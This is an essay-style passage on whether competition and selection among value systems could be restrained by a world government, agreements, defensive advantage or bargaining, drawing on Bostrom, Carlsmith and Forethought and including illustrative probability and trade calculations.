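The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for a single coordinating authority in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until the economy is highly productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, beings that do nothing but work displace those that spend some time on things they enjoy. Individuals who refused to change would lose ground to those who did. Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits led to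 success.

Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, calls a world with a single decision-making authority at the top a singleton. He argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve, but accepts that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

Countries might form a world government voluntarily by giving more power to international bodies, which now have little power to coerce anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. Alternatively, one country might grow fast enough to conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. If several countries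 accelerated together, though, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. A government that held together for a million years and then split into competing states would have prevented competition for only 0.1% of the next billion years. A world government might also decay from within without rivals to keep it efficient, as Hanson has suggested. If it met another civilisation in space, it would have to compete again.

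Selection could continue inside the government too. Officials would compete for posts, and those who most wanted power might be best at getting them.

### Agreements among many powers

Groups can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences to prevent overfishing. They divided the fishing grounds into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. As long as such an agreement holds, a group that cares about the harm doesn't fall behind one that would ignore it.

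Assadi uses political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why agreements fail. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both know the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning. The stronger country can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gave the stronger country between 50 and 70.

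If each country instead believes that it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60, and no division can satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but doing so may be dangerous. For example, the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without revealing information that would help an enemy plan one.

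Even countries that agree about their chances may not trust each other. Once the stronger country has 60% of the territory, it will be even stronger and may demand more.

Technology might help with both problems. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. AI systems might be able to show each other their code. Assadi doubts that this would always work, partly because of a 2015 programming contest. Contestants had to write software that appeared to check nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, which would have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If future AI systems resemble today's, their code may also reveal little about what they will do.

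### When defence is easy

A group that can easily defend itself doesn't need anyone's agreement. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who may have been able to remain hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have moved groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Until then, altruists could put off helping people, as Shulman's Eudaimonians plan to do.

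Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence, and the plan also depends on people being willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future.

Defence also protects only what a group holds, not its share of the total. The Andaman Islanders kept their islands, but they became a tiny fraction of humanity as farmers multiplied elsewhere. If altruists safely hold 50 units of resources while their rivals expand from 50 to 950, the altruists' share falls from half to 5%. They can still do as much good as before, but they have less influence over the rest of the world.

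### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three preventives were missing. On that assumption, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If these probabilities are, for example, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 15%. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance of either happening, the minimum falls to 12%.

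Assadi wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, not to argue for a particular probability. Even someone who thought each preventive was 80% likely, given that the earlier ones were missing, would have to give the possibility at least a 0.8% chance.

The weakest step is the assumption that unrestrained competition must lead to an evolutionary future. If the neutrality claim is correct, altruists could keep their share of influence without any of the three preventives, although they might waste a lot of resources on competing. If there is only a 70% chance that unrestrained competition would lead to a future almost nobody wanted, the minimum falls from 15% to 10.5%. None of these figures is the probability that selfishness will win, because competition could also spread some kind of altruism that nobody chose.

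### The price of restraint

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop some value systems from arising or becoming powerful, and he finds this frightening. Stopping them could mean limiting reproduction, economic growth, new technology or settlement in space. An authority strong enough to enforce such limits could become tyrannical. It might also protect incompetent institutions from better ones, or prevent people from discovering that the values it enforced were mistaken.

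A worldwide tyranny could be especially stable. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that its rulers would have no outside rivals to fall behind, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. They might even prefer stagnation, since new ideas could threaten them. Assadi adds that a decision to stop competition may have little effect if competition has shaped history more than deliberate decisions have.

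In another podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith discusses the view that competition exists at every level of society, so ending it would require "a kind of fractal totalitarianism". He replies that people may need to limit only a few kinds of competition, as they do now. For example, a modern economy lets firms take each other's customers but not burn down each other's factories.

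Carlsmith argues that we can be glad of what competition has produced and still have reason to stop it. He is responding to people who trust competition because it produced humans and everything they value. In his analogy, a process creates bigger and bigger fish, and each new kind eats the smaller ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized fish, but it has every reason to stop the process before it creates bigger ones.

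Restraint is less attractive if a highly competitive world would be good anyway. Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might contain consciousness. A highly competitive world would also need a great deal of knowledge to develop its technology, and its inhabitants might cooperate. It might be varied too, like an ecosystem in which different ways of life keep appearing. But selection would preserve these things only as far as they were useful.

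He doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. Accurate mathematics usually makes people more powerful, because it helps them do science. But if a false belief about one branch of mathematics brought more power, enough selection could produce minds that were right about everything except that branch. In the same way, if caring about what is good put superintelligent minds at a disadvantage, they might understand it but care too little to act on it.

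### Bargaining over the future

Groups with different values could also agree on how to divide the future between them. If each kept a fixed share, selection would not change average altruism, and nobody would have to suppress anyone else's values.

Groups might do even better by trading their shares than by keeping them, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. In one example, most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. Suppose there are 100 galaxies and the small group owns 1% of each. If it gives up its claim to the Milky Way in exchange for the rest, it goes from one galaxy's worth of resources to 99, and the majority still gets nearly everything it wants.

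Some groups could even use the same resources. If one wants people to be happy and another wants them to be wise, they could build a society whose members are both.

Trade could also help digital workers who have no bargaining power themselves. Suppose selfish people hold 95% of all income, and treating digital workers well would cost them 1% of that income. Altruists with the other 5% could pay the selfish people twice that cost to treat the workers well and still keep more than half of their own income.

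Trade achieves much less when groups want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, even though their aims look similar. Forethought thinks the timing of a bargain may also matter, because people are easier to satisfy while they still want ordinary comforts. Once they are rich, they may be left with wishes that no amount of resources would satisfy.

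Altruists would also be vulnerable to threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an altruist handed over some of her resources. An egoist is harder to threaten this way because he doesn't care what happens to others. If people carried out such threats, even rarely, the damage could be enormous. Suppose they used 2% of all resources for this, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a unit of the other 98% did good. The total harm would outweigh the total good.

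Other problems could arise before any bargaining began. If only a few people held power, there might be no altruists among them. A majority could also vote to ban something that a minority valued highly. Forethought lists another obstacle, an evolutionary future, in which competition might settle the outcome before anyone could strike a bargain.

Any bargain would then need to be enforced. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but Carlsmith considers this a strong assumption, especially while technology is still changing. If some groups rejected every offer, the others might unite to restrain them. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith said he could imagine this working, but he was uneasy about treating any group as civilisation's enemy and wanted bargains to include everyone wherever possible.

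### Whose values would last?

A successful bargain would preserve the values of whoever held power at the time. If egoists controlled 90% of all resources when they made the bargain, they could expect to keep about 90% of the influence and would have good reason to want the division to be permanent.

Whether altruists should want competition to stop depends on how it is changing their share. In the earlier illustration, selection for patience cut altruists' share from 21% to 10%, so they would have kept a larger share if competition had stopped at the start. When patient altruists outnumbered the other patient groups, selection raised altruists' share instead, and stopping competition would have prevented that gain.

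An agreement could fix how much each group controls without fixing what its members believe. Altruists might then persuade the members of a selfish group to use its resources differently, even though no group could outgrow another. But leaders who expected to lose that argument would have a reason to demand limits on persuasion in the agreement.
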